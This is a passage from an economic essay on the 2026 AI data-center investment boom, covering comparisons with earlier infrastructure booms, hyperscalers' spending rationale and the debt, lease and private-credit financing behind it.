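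Where AI ranks against the railroads depends on what the figures include. Van Nieuwerburgh has acknowledged that he compiled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. AI's closest equivalent to rolling stock is computing equipment, which accounts for about 68 percent of the cost of a campus. Without it, AI's share would be about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half that of the railroads.

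Comparing spending in single years gives a different ranking. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts railroads at 6.0 percent of GDP, highways at 2.0 percent and telecommunications at 1.2 percent. The five hyperscalers' 2026 budgets, which include spending abroad, equal about 2.5 percent of US GDP. By this measure, AI is larger than every earlier boom in the table except the railroads, and it may surpass those too if Van Nieuwerburgh's projection comes true.

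A boom's size is a poor guide to how it ends. The telecommunications boom was one of the smallest in the table but ended very badly for investors. Governments paid for the interstate highways, mostly with fuel taxes, so no shareholders expected a return. Many electricity companies had local monopolies, which protected them from price wars. The railroads and telecommunications networks are more like AI because competing private companies built them with other people's money.

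The railroad boom ended in 1873, when the financier Jay Cooke's bank failed. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to Tiarsmith.

The telecommunications boom rested on a belief that internet traffic would grow extraordinarily fast. Publicly traded American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. By 2002, carriers were using only 2.7 percent of the country's fiber-optic lines. That figure somewhat exaggerates the glut, because digging a trench costs far more than adding spare strands to the cable, so carriers sensibly lay more than they need. But prices also fell, by around 90 percent on some long-distance routes. The network owners Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78 percent from its March 2000 peak and did not regain that level until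 2015.

Accounts differ on who bore those losses. Judge writes that the crash wiped out creditors as well as shareholders. According to EPI, companies had raised most of their money by selling shares, so shareholders took the losses and the damage did not spread through the financial system. The accounts fit different companies, since internet start-ups mostly sold shares while network builders such as WorldCom borrowed heavily. AI data centers look more like the network builders because they take a long time to build and carry growing debts.

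### Why AI data centers differ from unused fiber

Much of the fiber sat unused for years, whereas AI data centers usually have customers as soon as they open. In 2025 less than 1 percent of data-center space in Northern Virginia was vacant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Build the infrastructure, build the AI boom*. Microsoft still reported in October 2026 that demand exceeded its supply. This is good evidence that the industry has not yet built too much.

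Low vacancy is weaker evidence about 2029, when many of the sites now under construction will be open. It also shows only that tenants have signed leases, and some of those tenants are AI labs that still pay part of their rent with investors' money. Full use doesn't guarantee a good price either, since owners benefit from keeping expensive chips running at any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep. An AI glut might therefore push rents down while data centers stay busy.

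The other important difference is that the largest builders are profitable. In early 2026 EPI found that companies were still paying for most of the buildout out of their profits, unlike the telecommunications companies of the 1990s, but that protection is shrinking. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest American technology companies spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time. That comparison probably uses profit rather than operating cash flow, since Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' spending to exceed their operating cash flow only in 2026.

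Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are unlikely to default if AI disappoints, because their older businesses are profitable. Their shareholders could still earn a poor return on hundreds of billions of dollars. Neoclouds and independent developers have no such profits. A railroad-style bust could help the strongest companies by letting them absorb their rivals, as Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026). With fewer competitors, the survivors might earn good returns on data centers they bought cheaply after the original investors had lost most of their money.

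## The case that the spending will pay for itself

The executives who approve the spending argue that a glut is unlikely because customers want more computing than the companies can supply. They expect the cash they are spending now to return as much larger profits. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all made versions of this case when they reported results in the second half of October.

### What the companies told investors in October

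Amazon made the boldest forecast. Jassy said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that he had told investors in the summer that even a $220 billion budget would not let Amazon meet all of this year's demand.

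Jassy expects Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, to grow by 40 percent in each of the next two years. He thinks its annual sales will pass $1 trillion in five to ten years, D'Innocenzio reports. AWS now sells $184 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. To reach $1 trillion in five years, it would have to grow by about 40 percent every year. If it meets Jassy's forecast for the first two years, it would need only about 14 percent a year after that to get there in ten years.

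Jassy said that operating margins on AI were "rapidly improving" and were ahead of those in Amazon's ordinary cloud business at a similar stage. He expects a strong return on the capital invested. Amazon has planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters and can see its largest capacity deals into 2029, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Margins can improve rapidly and still be low, so Jassy's comment is better evidence of their direction than of profit.

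Microsoft, which also reported more demand than it could supply, is under less financial strain than Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Herrera reports that Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027. Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion over the year to September. Alphabet's was negative by $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and Meta's also turned negative.

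Alphabet and Meta can also earn a return without renting out chips, if AI improves the products they already sell. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was helping Google search queries grow at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's search revenue rose 12 percent and Meta's total revenue rose 26 percent, but neither company can observe how much it would have earned without AI, so outsiders have to take much of this benefit on trust.

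There is less evidence that AI has cut the companies' own costs. Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9 percent, but AWS earned almost two-thirds of the operating profit, so the record may owe more to selling computing than to using AI inside the company. Amazon also laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) does not attribute those cuts to AI, and counting them as AI savings would be a mistake.

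### Why building too little may cost more than building too much

Jassy also called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead, according to 龙. If a leading position brings large profits for many years, a company that builds too little may lose far more than one that builds too much.

Suppose extra capacity would bring a company $500 billion in future profit if demand is strong, and lose it $100 billion if demand is weak. Building it breaks even when the chance of strong demand is one in six:

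$$\frac{1}{6}\times 500 = \frac{5}{6}\times 100$$

Building is the sensible choice at any better odds, so a chief executive who thinks a glut is more likely than not can still have good reason to keep ordering chips.

This is a serious defense of each company's spending considered separately, but all five hyperscalers depend on roughly the same demand. If that demand turns out to be weak, they will lose money together, even though each made a reasonable decision.

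Competition makes the problem worse. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz about research races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each company invests as if it might capture an outsized share of the market, so together they invest more than they would if they cooperated. Wachter and Wachter think the AI buildout is such a race, because five companies are building for overlapping markets.

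A simple contest gives a sense of the size of the effect. Say that five companies compete for profits worth $5 trillion before the cost of building, and each wins a share of the profits equal to its share of the total spending. A company will keep spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar. With $n$ identical companies and a prize of $V$, that happens when each spends

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V = \frac{4}{25}\times 5 = 0.8 \text{ trillion dollars}$$

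Together they spend $4 trillion to win $5 trillion, and each is left with $200 billion. If they all halved their spending, they would divide the prize the same way and each keep $600 billion. But if one company went back to spending $800 billion while its rivals stayed at $400 billion, it would win a third of the prize and keep about $867 billion. Each company therefore has a reason to outspend the others, and competition law would generally forbid them from agreeing to limit spending.

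In the previous section's example of a glut, the companies overestimated their market shares. Here they estimate everything correctly and still spend 80 percent of the prize's value to win it. The spending pays for itself, but with little margin for error. If the prize turned out to be worth $4 trillion, the companies would make no profit.

The contest leaves out the possibility that more computing also makes the prize larger by allowing better products. It also assumes that there is a lasting prize. Jassy himself expects six to eight AI models to be capable of at least 95 percent of workloads within two to three years, and most customers to use several. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has promoted software that sends each request to the model that suits it best, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). Easy switching between models would make any lab's lead less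 valuable.

The cloud companies may have a more durable advantage. Jassy says a customer that stores its data with Amazon will want to run AI close to that data, and will then also buy more ordinary computing and storage. He estimates that about 85 percent of the world's technology spending is still outside the cloud. If he is right, a cloud company can win a customer's whole computing budget without owning the best model.

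### What the investment implies about expected growth

Wachter and Wachter use revealed preference, an economic method of inferring what people believe or want from what they pay for. If companies invest only when they expect to at least break even, the size of their investment shows how productive they must expect AI to be.

The five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was flat at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. Wachter and Wachter put actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 at a total of $2,452 billion. They assume AI equipment lasts four years, so a quarter of it needs replacing each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough for replacement, the companies owned equipment worth $620 billion before the boom.

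A jump in productivity makes more equipment worth owning. In their model, if productivity rises by a factor of $B$, the best amount of equipment rises by the same factor. The four years of spending must then satisfy

$$2452 = 620\left[0.25 + (B-1) + 3\times 0.25\,B\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment in the first year. The second is the cost of the expansion, and the third is the cost of replacing equipment from the larger stock in the remaining three years. The solution is $B \approx 2.7$, the near-tripling of productivity that Knowledge at Wharton reported. If productivity rose by less, the companies would be investing at a loss.

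From 2028 the model becomes more speculative. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent to represent the greatest uncertainty, not to estimate the likelihood of a breakthrough. Across the scenarios, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative US economic growth by 2030, and its share of the economy reaches 8 to 39 percent.

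They also arrive at long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, using share prices instead of capital spending. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends equal to 1.06 percent of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of about 8 percent after inflation. If dividends supply 1 percent of it, growth in dividends has to supply the rest:

$$8\% - 1\% = 7\%$$

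The model matches this 7 percent to the growth of the AI sector, which requires about a 4 percent chance of a new productivity jump each year after 2030. It is not a forecast that the whole economy will grow by 7 percent a year. In the most modest scenario, AI adds about 30 percentage points to the size of the economy by 2050 on the expected path, and 58 points if things go unusually well.

The 7 percent figure depends much more on the assumed 8 percent return than on share prices. A 12 percent fall in share prices, about the size of the drop from October's record to the November low, would raise the dividend yield only from 1.06 to about 1.2 percent and leave the implied growth rate almost unchanged. If investors accepted a 6 percent return, implied growth would be about 5 percent. Counting the cash that companies return through share buybacks would lower the estimate further.

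The risk around these averages is large because long-run growth in the model comes from rare jumps, and decades could pass without one. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this uncertainty should raise the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about 3 percentage points. AI would then have to earn more to satisfy investors, which makes the spending harder to justify.

Wachter and Wachter say they measured the jump in productivity that managers believe has happened. The managers could be wrong, as they were about fiber-optic cable in the 1990s. Competition could also push companies to spend more than any consistent set of beliefs would support. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The required jump then ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

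I doubt this settles the question, since a company that hopes to take customers from its rivals needs more equipment even if productivity stays the same. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, and its 6.1 probably reflects an attempt to catch up with larger cloud companies. As in the one-in-six example, a company may also build because strong demand is possible and would be very profitable, without believing it is likely.

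The spending could also understate the true jump, because cautious managers may invest less than they should and a company with monopoly power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The result still rules out the possibility that companies expected AI to be only a modest improvement on ordinary software, since they would then have had no reason to spend this much.

### Competing for wages instead of software budgets

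To earn that much, AI companies probably have to sell something more valuable than software. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year. Wachter and Wachter use $175,000 as the average yearly value of a cognitive worker's output, or $700 for each of 250 working days. A model that can finish a programmer's day of work on its own could therefore bring in much more than a subscription does. A company that paid $100 for one such task every working day would spend $25,000 a year, about a hundred times the price of the subscription.

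The customer in this example seems to save $600 a day. If a programmer spends two hours checking the result, the saving falls to about $425. To realize the saving, the company also has to hire fewer people or find other valuable work for the ones it has. Otherwise it pays for the AI on top of its existing wage bill.

Nadella described the same shift on Microsoft's call. He expects AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to create "business-funded demand" as they take on more valuable work, with spending tied to what they deliver. The number of customers paying by usage for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, rose by more than 75 percent in the quarter. Millward reports that Hood expects other users to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers have. The argument from wages is so far strongest in software, where customers can often test the result before relying on it.

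In 2025 PIMCO, a large bond investment firm, estimated that $200 billion of servers could serve about 4.9 billion monthly users. At $20 a month each, those users would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. If that revenue came only from labor savings, workers' share of US national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points. It fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad.

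PIMCO's calculation assumes that the AI industry collects the entire saving. Customers would then have no financial reason to switch, so sellers have to leave them some of it. US employees earn very roughly $15 trillion a year, about half of national income. The table shows the share of the value that sellers would need to collect as revenue to reach PIMCO's $1.2 trillion, or the $2.5 trillion a year required in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026).

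| US work done by AI, valued at current pay | Share needed for $1.2 trillion | Share needed for $2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% ($1.5 trillion) | 80% | more than all of it |
| 20% ($3 trillion) | 40% | 83% |
| 40% ($6 trillion) | 20% | 42% |

According to Ivezic, AI would have to do the work of 25 million or 250 million people to meet the requirement, depending on how much of the value its sellers keep. Those numbers are consistent with each job being worth $100,000 and sellers keeping all of that value in the first case and a tenth in the second. At $100,000 per job, sellers who relied on American wages alone would need to keep at least 16 percent, even if AI did all 159 million jobs in the United States.

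A tenth is about the share that competition left the sellers in the earlier $100 task example. So the wage argument shows that the market is large enough, but sellers also need enough pricing power to keep a fair part of it. Selling abroad would make this easier, as would any products AI creates that no one could make before. PIMCO concluded that investors were already counting on new products, because the labor savings required without them would be so large.

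### Full data centers and profitable ones

The reported shortages show that customers want more capacity at today's prices, but those prices may be too low. If a cloud company rented out chips for less than they cost to own and run, it would have a long waiting list and lose money on every customer.

Profits are therefore a better test, and the recent figures support the optimists. AWS's operating income rose 55 percent to $17.77 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is about 39 percent of its sales, up from 35 percent a year earlier. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24 percent to 36 percent. Both businesses became more profitable even though their depreciation expenses rose, which would be hard to explain if they were selling most of their new capacity at a loss.

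Amazon's return on its investment can also be estimated roughly from the increase in AWS's operating income, which comes to about $25 billion a year. Amazon's capital spending was about $116 billion in the year to September 2025 and $211 billion in the following year. The added profit, before tax, is 22 percent of the first year's spending and 12 percent of the second's. The true return may be nearer 22 percent, since equipment takes time to install and start earning. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require 15 percent a year from AI capital, so on this evidence the spending could plausibly be earning enough.

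The estimate is crude. Some of the capital spending went to warehouses, satellites and the replacement of old equipment, which makes the return look too low. But the added profit includes ordinary cloud services, which neither cloud business separates from AI in its operating income, and this makes the return on AI look too high. Much of the newest equipment is also not in service yet, so it has not reduced profit.

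Profit also depends heavily on who owns the capacity, even when demand is the same and every chip is busy. Jassy said that a cloud company's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it rents from a neocloud than when it leases a data center long term. At AWS's current margin, that would cut profit on every $100 of sales from $39 to about $4. Jassy was promoting Amazon's own approach, so the exact gap deserves some caution.

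Rising equipment costs have a similar effect. Jassy said expensive memory chips were the main reason Amazon raised this year's budget in July. To that extent, Amazon is paying more for the same computing power, so each unit has to earn more than the company had planned.

Another weakness is where the customers' money comes from. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to another $15 billion, according to Herrera, so Anthropic may pay part of its bill with Amazon's own money. Nadella told investors that selling a lot of capacity to about four customers could produce a few quarters of growth, but that he did not consider that a business.

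## The case that the main danger lies in the financing

A company that misjudges demand for its data centers mainly hurts its shareholders if it paid for them with its own profits, but if it borrowed the money, the losses can also reach its lenders and the people whose savings those lenders invest. Tobias Adrian, who heads the monetary and capital markets department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a European Central Bank forum in June that large technology companies' borrowing worried him more than AI share prices, according to 新浪财经's *IMF官员预警AI相关债务杠杆 称比估值更令人担忧* (2026).

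Adrian did not think the market was necessarily in a bubble. Investors' expectations were extremely aggressive, but profits had exceeded them. Software shares had also fallen while chipmakers' shares rose, whereas in a typical bubble investors buy everything. He was concerned that companies were selling bonds that run for several years, and sometimes more than ten, to buy chips that may be outdated much sooner. 李 explains this concern more fully in *AI最大风险不是泡沫，而是“借钱狂奔”！IMF发出警告*.

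Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for ten years and buys chips that last five years. Ignoring interest, it has to set aside $2 billion a year from what the chips earn to repay the loan when they wear out. If AI revenue disappoints and it sets aside only $1 billion a year, after five years it has $5 billion in savings, a $10 billion debt and no working chips. To stay in business, it buys a second set with its savings and another $5 billion loan. It now owes $15 billion and owns $10 billion of chips.

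Long loans do have an advantage, because lenders can't demand their money back as soon as the chips fall short of expectations. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements in March 2026, found that most of the hyperscalers' new bonds ran for more than five years, which secures funding for projects that take years to build. The mismatch Adrian described therefore makes a sudden cash crisis less likely, but gives unprofitable debt more time to build up.

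Borrowing also concentrates losses. If the owners of a $10 billion data center paid for all of it themselves, a 10 percent fall in its value costs them 10 percent of their investment. If they put in $2 billion and borrowed the rest, the same fall costs them half their investment, and a 20 percent fall costs them all of it. Any further loss falls on the lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks debt probably often pays for 70 to 80 percent of data-center buildings and their power supply. The hyperscalers' accounts look much safer because these companies spend their own cash mostly on computing equipment, while outside investors borrow against the buildings.

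### How the companies ran short of their own cash

The hyperscalers started the boom with less debt than most American companies and paid for much of their investment out of operating cash flow. Operating cash flow no longer covers that investment at three of the five companies. In the table, each company's operating cash flow is the sum of its reported free cash flow and its capital spending. Meta's free cash flow comes from EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026).

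| Company and period | Capital spending ($bn) | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) | Share of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September | about 211 | about 168 | −42.4 | 80% |
| Alphabet, third quarter | 51.4 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 82% |
| Meta, third quarter | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 | 94% |

*亚马逊拓展融资工具 设立最高800亿美元硬件担保融资安排* (中财网, 2026) cites Amazon's third-quarter results for the $42.4 billion outflow, which is consistent with the company's other numbers. The outflow implies that Amazon's business generated about $168 billion in cash over the year. Operating profit was running at roughly $110 billion a year in the third quarter, and depreciation could easily account for most of the difference at a company that buys this much equipment.

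Amazon's own business therefore still paid for about four-fifths of its capital spending. But the company needs more than $42.4 billion in outside money, because free cash flow leaves out its investments in other companies, such as Anthropic. By June, Amazon's total debt had grown by half in a year to more than $225 billion, according to *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is an increase of about $75 billion, though some measures of debt include leases.

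In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that meeting the hyperscalers' additional computing needs from 2025 to 2028 would take about $2.9 trillion, more than half of it from outside investors. In June 2026 West (2026) cited a similar projection in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. Van Nieuwerburgh gives Morgan Stanley's breakdown of the debt, which makes up about 40 percent of the total:

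- $800 billion from private credit
- $200 billion from corporate debt
- $150 billion from structured finance, in which investors buy claims on the income from data centers

These estimates already look low. The five hyperscalers' spending in 2025 and 2026, plus the Wall Street consensus for 2027, comes to more than $2.3 trillion. For the estimates to hold, spending in 2028 would have to be less than $600 billion, about half of what analysts expect for 2027.

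Companies could also raise money by selling new shares, but *Financing the AI boom*, the January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, explains why they have mostly preferred debt. New shares dilute the existing owners' stakes, and AI share prices are so volatile that a company may have only brief periods when it can sell at a good price. The November selloff has made selling shares even less attractive.

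### Where the outside money comes from

Corporate bondholders lend to the whole company, so Amazon can use its retail profits to repay bonds that pay for AI chips. The five hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Technology companies' share of the bonds sold worldwide by nonfinancial companies rose from 11.6 to 16.7 percent that year, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026).

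Amazon has borrowed from many lenders this year. It sold a record C$14 billion of bonds in Canada and within days agreed to a $17.5 billion loan led by Citigroup. It returned to the US bond market in July and sold its first bonds in British pounds in September. Amazon probably borrows in several currencies because many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, so a heavy borrower has to keep finding new lenders.

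When a company leases, the landlord often does the borrowing. Moody's counted $970 billion in hyperscaler lease commitments, of which about $660 billion did not appear on the companies' balance sheets. US accounting rules keep leases off the balance sheet until they start, and Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts such commitments at 113 percent of the five companies' adjusted debt. The amount has probably grown a lot since then. By October, Meta alone had $355.7 billion of future lease obligations, according to 金融界's *标普将Meta评级展望调至负面，维持AA-评级并称其AI创收能力弱于同行* (2026).

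Companies now lease chips as well as buildings. On October 26, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, disclosed about $40 billion of financing commitments under which entities owned by the investment firm Apollo will buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX. Amazon had largely avoided such deals, but at the start of October it was in talks to move about $8 billion of Nvidia chips into a financing vehicle and lease them back, according to The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026). Amazon would get the cash immediately and pay rent for years.

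Private credit funds raise money from investors, negotiate loans directly with borrowers and usually hold them until the borrowers repay. These loans suit data centers because a lender can tailor the terms to construction delays or a late power connection. The January bulletin estimates private credit loans to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion, almost 8 percent of all private credit loans, and projects that they will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley's breakdown projects that private credit will supply $800 billion by 2028.

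Loans secured on chips work much like car loans. Between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028, Amazon can borrow up to $80 billion against hardware it buys, and the lenders will have a claim on some of that hardware if Amazon doesn't repay. Amazon has not borrowed any of the money yet. The company's filing does not specify which assets will serve as security, and a spokesperson declined to comment, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026). Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said Amazon was looking for responsible ways to finance its growth.

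Amazon's total commitments, including debt, interest, future leases and equipment orders, reached $883 billion at the end of September. They had grown by 36 percent, or about $234 billion, in three months. The full $80 billion would cover roughly a third of that increase.

Lenders often rely more on the customer renting the chips than on the chips themselves. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, by the venture capital firm Wing, compares several loans to one borrower, all backed by the same kind of chips. Their interest rates ranged from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending on who had contracted to use the chips and for how long. On a $10 billion loan, that difference comes to $325 million a year. Chips are hard to value as security because companies negotiate most rentals privately, and the research firm SemiAnalysis says there is no active market to indicate future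 resale values. If the customer stops paying, lenders could end up owning chips of uncertain value.

A guarantee lets a weaker company borrow on a stronger one's credit. Suppose a small developer wants $1 billion for a data center whose only tenant is a start-up. Lenders may refuse, or charge a very high rate. If Alphabet promises to pay the rent whenever the start-up can't, the lenders can treat the loan almost as if Alphabet were the tenant. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of guarantees, equal to about half of its capital spending for 2026.

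In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy, through early 2032, computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. An analysis from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes this as Nvidia guaranteeing the residual value of its own hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Broadcom has provided a backstop for equipment that Anthropic uses.

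If companies stop renting AI chips, lenders will need these guarantees when the guarantors are less able to pay. Nvidia, for example, will sell fewer chips in the same year that it has to pay for CoreWeave's unused capacity. Nvidia could easily afford $6.3 billion, but the danger would be greater if many guarantors had to pay at once.

| Source of money | Rough size | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
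| Hyperscaler bonds | more than $100 billion sold in 2025 | BIS |
| Leases not on hyperscalers' balance sheets | $660 billion | Van Nieuwerburgh, citing Moody's |
| Private credit to AI-related companies | more than $200 billion outstanding | *Financing the AI boom* |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | about $60 billion | Chicago Booth |
| Specialist computing companies' loans secured on chips and other assets | about $35 billion | Chicago Booth |
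| Supplier financing and guarantees | no reliable total | Chicago Booth |

Adding up the table would count some money twice. For example, if a private credit fund lends to a company that buys a building and leases it to Meta, the table includes both the loan and the lease.

### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion, a data center campus of about 2 gigawatts, combines several of these methods. Meta originally owned the whole project, then sold 80 percent of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. That price values the project's total equity at about $3.1 billion. The resulting joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025.

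| Who has money in Hyperion | Amount ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | 27 | about 90% |
| Blue Owl, with 80% of the equity | 2.5 | about 8% |
| Meta, with 20% of the equity | about 0.6 | about 2% |

The Hyperion project operates through a network of special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to own it and borrow against it. If one of them fails, its lenders can claim the campus and the payments under its contracts with Meta, but not Meta's other businesses. Meta's own debt ratio, measured against the book value of its equity, was 25 percent at the end of 2025, compared with 90 percent at Hyperion.

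The $30 billion probably doesn't include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's average costs, the building and power supply for 2 gigawatts would come to about $26 billion, and the computing equipment would add $56 billion. Hyperion's bonds therefore seem to pay mostly for assets that last for decades, so Adrian's worry about long loans for short-lived chips applies less to these bonds than to the debt that pays for the computing equipment.

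Beignet's lenders wanted steady payments until the debt matures in 2049, while Meta wanted to be free to give up all or part of the campus if its needs changed. They compromised on five four-year leases, starting in 2029, and a guarantee by Meta of the campus's resale value. Shaping Tomorrow mentions a $28 billion guarantee by Meta, which is almost certainly this one because the amount is so close to the size of the debt.

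Suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when the guaranteed value is $20 billion. If the campus sells for $12 billion, Meta pays the $8 billion difference. If it sells for $22 billion, Meta pays nothing.

Under US accounting rules, Meta records neither the future leases nor the guarantee as a liability. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta must either renew or leave, so one of the two is certain to come due. That is slightly too strong, because Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed amount.

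This arrangement costs Meta more than ordinary borrowing. Beignet's bonds pay 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Over the 20 years of leases, the difference comes to

$$27 \times 0.01 \times 20 = 5.4 \text{ billion dollars}$$

This agrees with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of more than $5 billion. Beignet pays the interest, but Meta covers it through higher rent.

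Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted the extra cost to protect its credit rating and, above all, its share price. Investors value Meta more like a fast-growing software company than an owner of infrastructure, and a large debt on its balance sheet could change that. The $5.4 billion is less than 0.4 percent of Meta's $1.5 trillion market value, so even a tiny benefit to the share price would cover it. Meta also gets the right to leave, which an ordinary 24-year bond would not provide.

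Leasing instead of borrowing helps the share price only if investors focus less on leases than on debt. Leases may be getting harder to overlook, because S&P mentioned Meta's lease commitments when it reviewed the company's credit in October.

If Meta leaves and the campus is worth much less than it cost, Blue Owl's investors and Meta would probably lose their equity first. Meta would then pay under its guarantee. The bondholders would lose money only if Meta couldn't pay or if the guarantee fell short of the remaining debt. Meta also bears the risk of construction problems, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's lecture slides, *Data Centers* (2026). The bonds rose in price after Beignet issued them, so investors apparently thought the extra interest was generous for a risk so close to Meta's own. Most of the risk seems to have stayed with Meta, even though most of the debt is in another company's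 name.

### How losses would spread

Weak demand would probably hurt landlords more than the hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a hyperscaler that needs less computing can move work out of leased data centers and into its own. Suppose a company uses 10 gigawatts, of which it owns 6 and leases 4. If its needs fall by 10 percent, it can let leases on 1 gigawatt expire, and its landlords lose a quarter of their business with the company.

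Deals among AI companies could make the damage worse. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that the IMF reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If one of these companies got into trouble, its suppliers would have to lower their revenue forecasts, and the debt in those deals would become riskier because lenders had counted on that revenue.

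Pension funds and insurers are exposed because they invest in private credit and in the bonds of companies such as Beignet. PIMCO, which manages money for many such institutions, holds some of the Hyperion debt. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell, and increasingly rely on the same asset managers. In a crisis, many of them could need cash at once. They would have to sell whatever they could, including ordinary shares and government bonds, which would also lower the prices of investments unrelated to AI.

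Data centers have also become less useful for spreading risk. Van Nieuwerburgh found that in earlier years, a 10 percent fall in the stock market went with a fall of about 5 percent in the shares of American companies that own and rent out data centers. By 2025, it went with a fall of about 10 percent. A pension fund that bought data centers as a safe source of rent may see them lose value at the same time as its technology shares.

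Some private credit funds have promised to lend whenever their borrowers ask. Borrowers are most likely to ask when they can't get money elsewhere, which is also when the funds' investors may be short of cash. The funds can then draw on credit lines from banks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put banks' direct exposure to private credit at about $220 billion, counting used and unused credit lines. Shaping Tomorrow reports commercial estimates of $270 billion to $500 billion.

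Most banks could probably absorb losses on that scale, though some are weaker. In the IMF's latest stress test, which modeled a severe economic downturn, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The test measures banks' general vulnerability and does not estimate their losses on AI.

Households would feel the losses mainly through share prices and jobs. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks a slump would weaken the economy mainly through falling share prices and lower AI investment. He finds the added damage from fragile financing much harder to assess. US shares lost roughly $8.6 trillion between October and November 20. Assuming American households bore $6 trillion of that, their yearly spending would have fallen by $180 billion, or a little over half a percent of GDP,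 if prices had stayed at that level and households had cut 3 cents of yearly spending for each dollar lost.

A halt in construction would reduce growth further. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the United States would basically be in recession without data centers. That is probably an exaggeration, because the country imports much of the equipment and imports don't add to American GDP. In the year after earlier investment booms ended, growth was more than one percentage point below its average during the boom, according to the January bulletin.

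For now, losses on AI loans would be much smaller than the losses on shares. If half of the $200 billion of private credit loans to AI-related companies defaulted and the lenders recovered half of that money, they would lose $50 billion. The S&P 500 lost more than 150 times as much in market value between its October record and November 20. But loan losses could do more harm per dollar, because the lenders may owe money that they would struggle to repay.

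### Why regulators were calm, and what has changed

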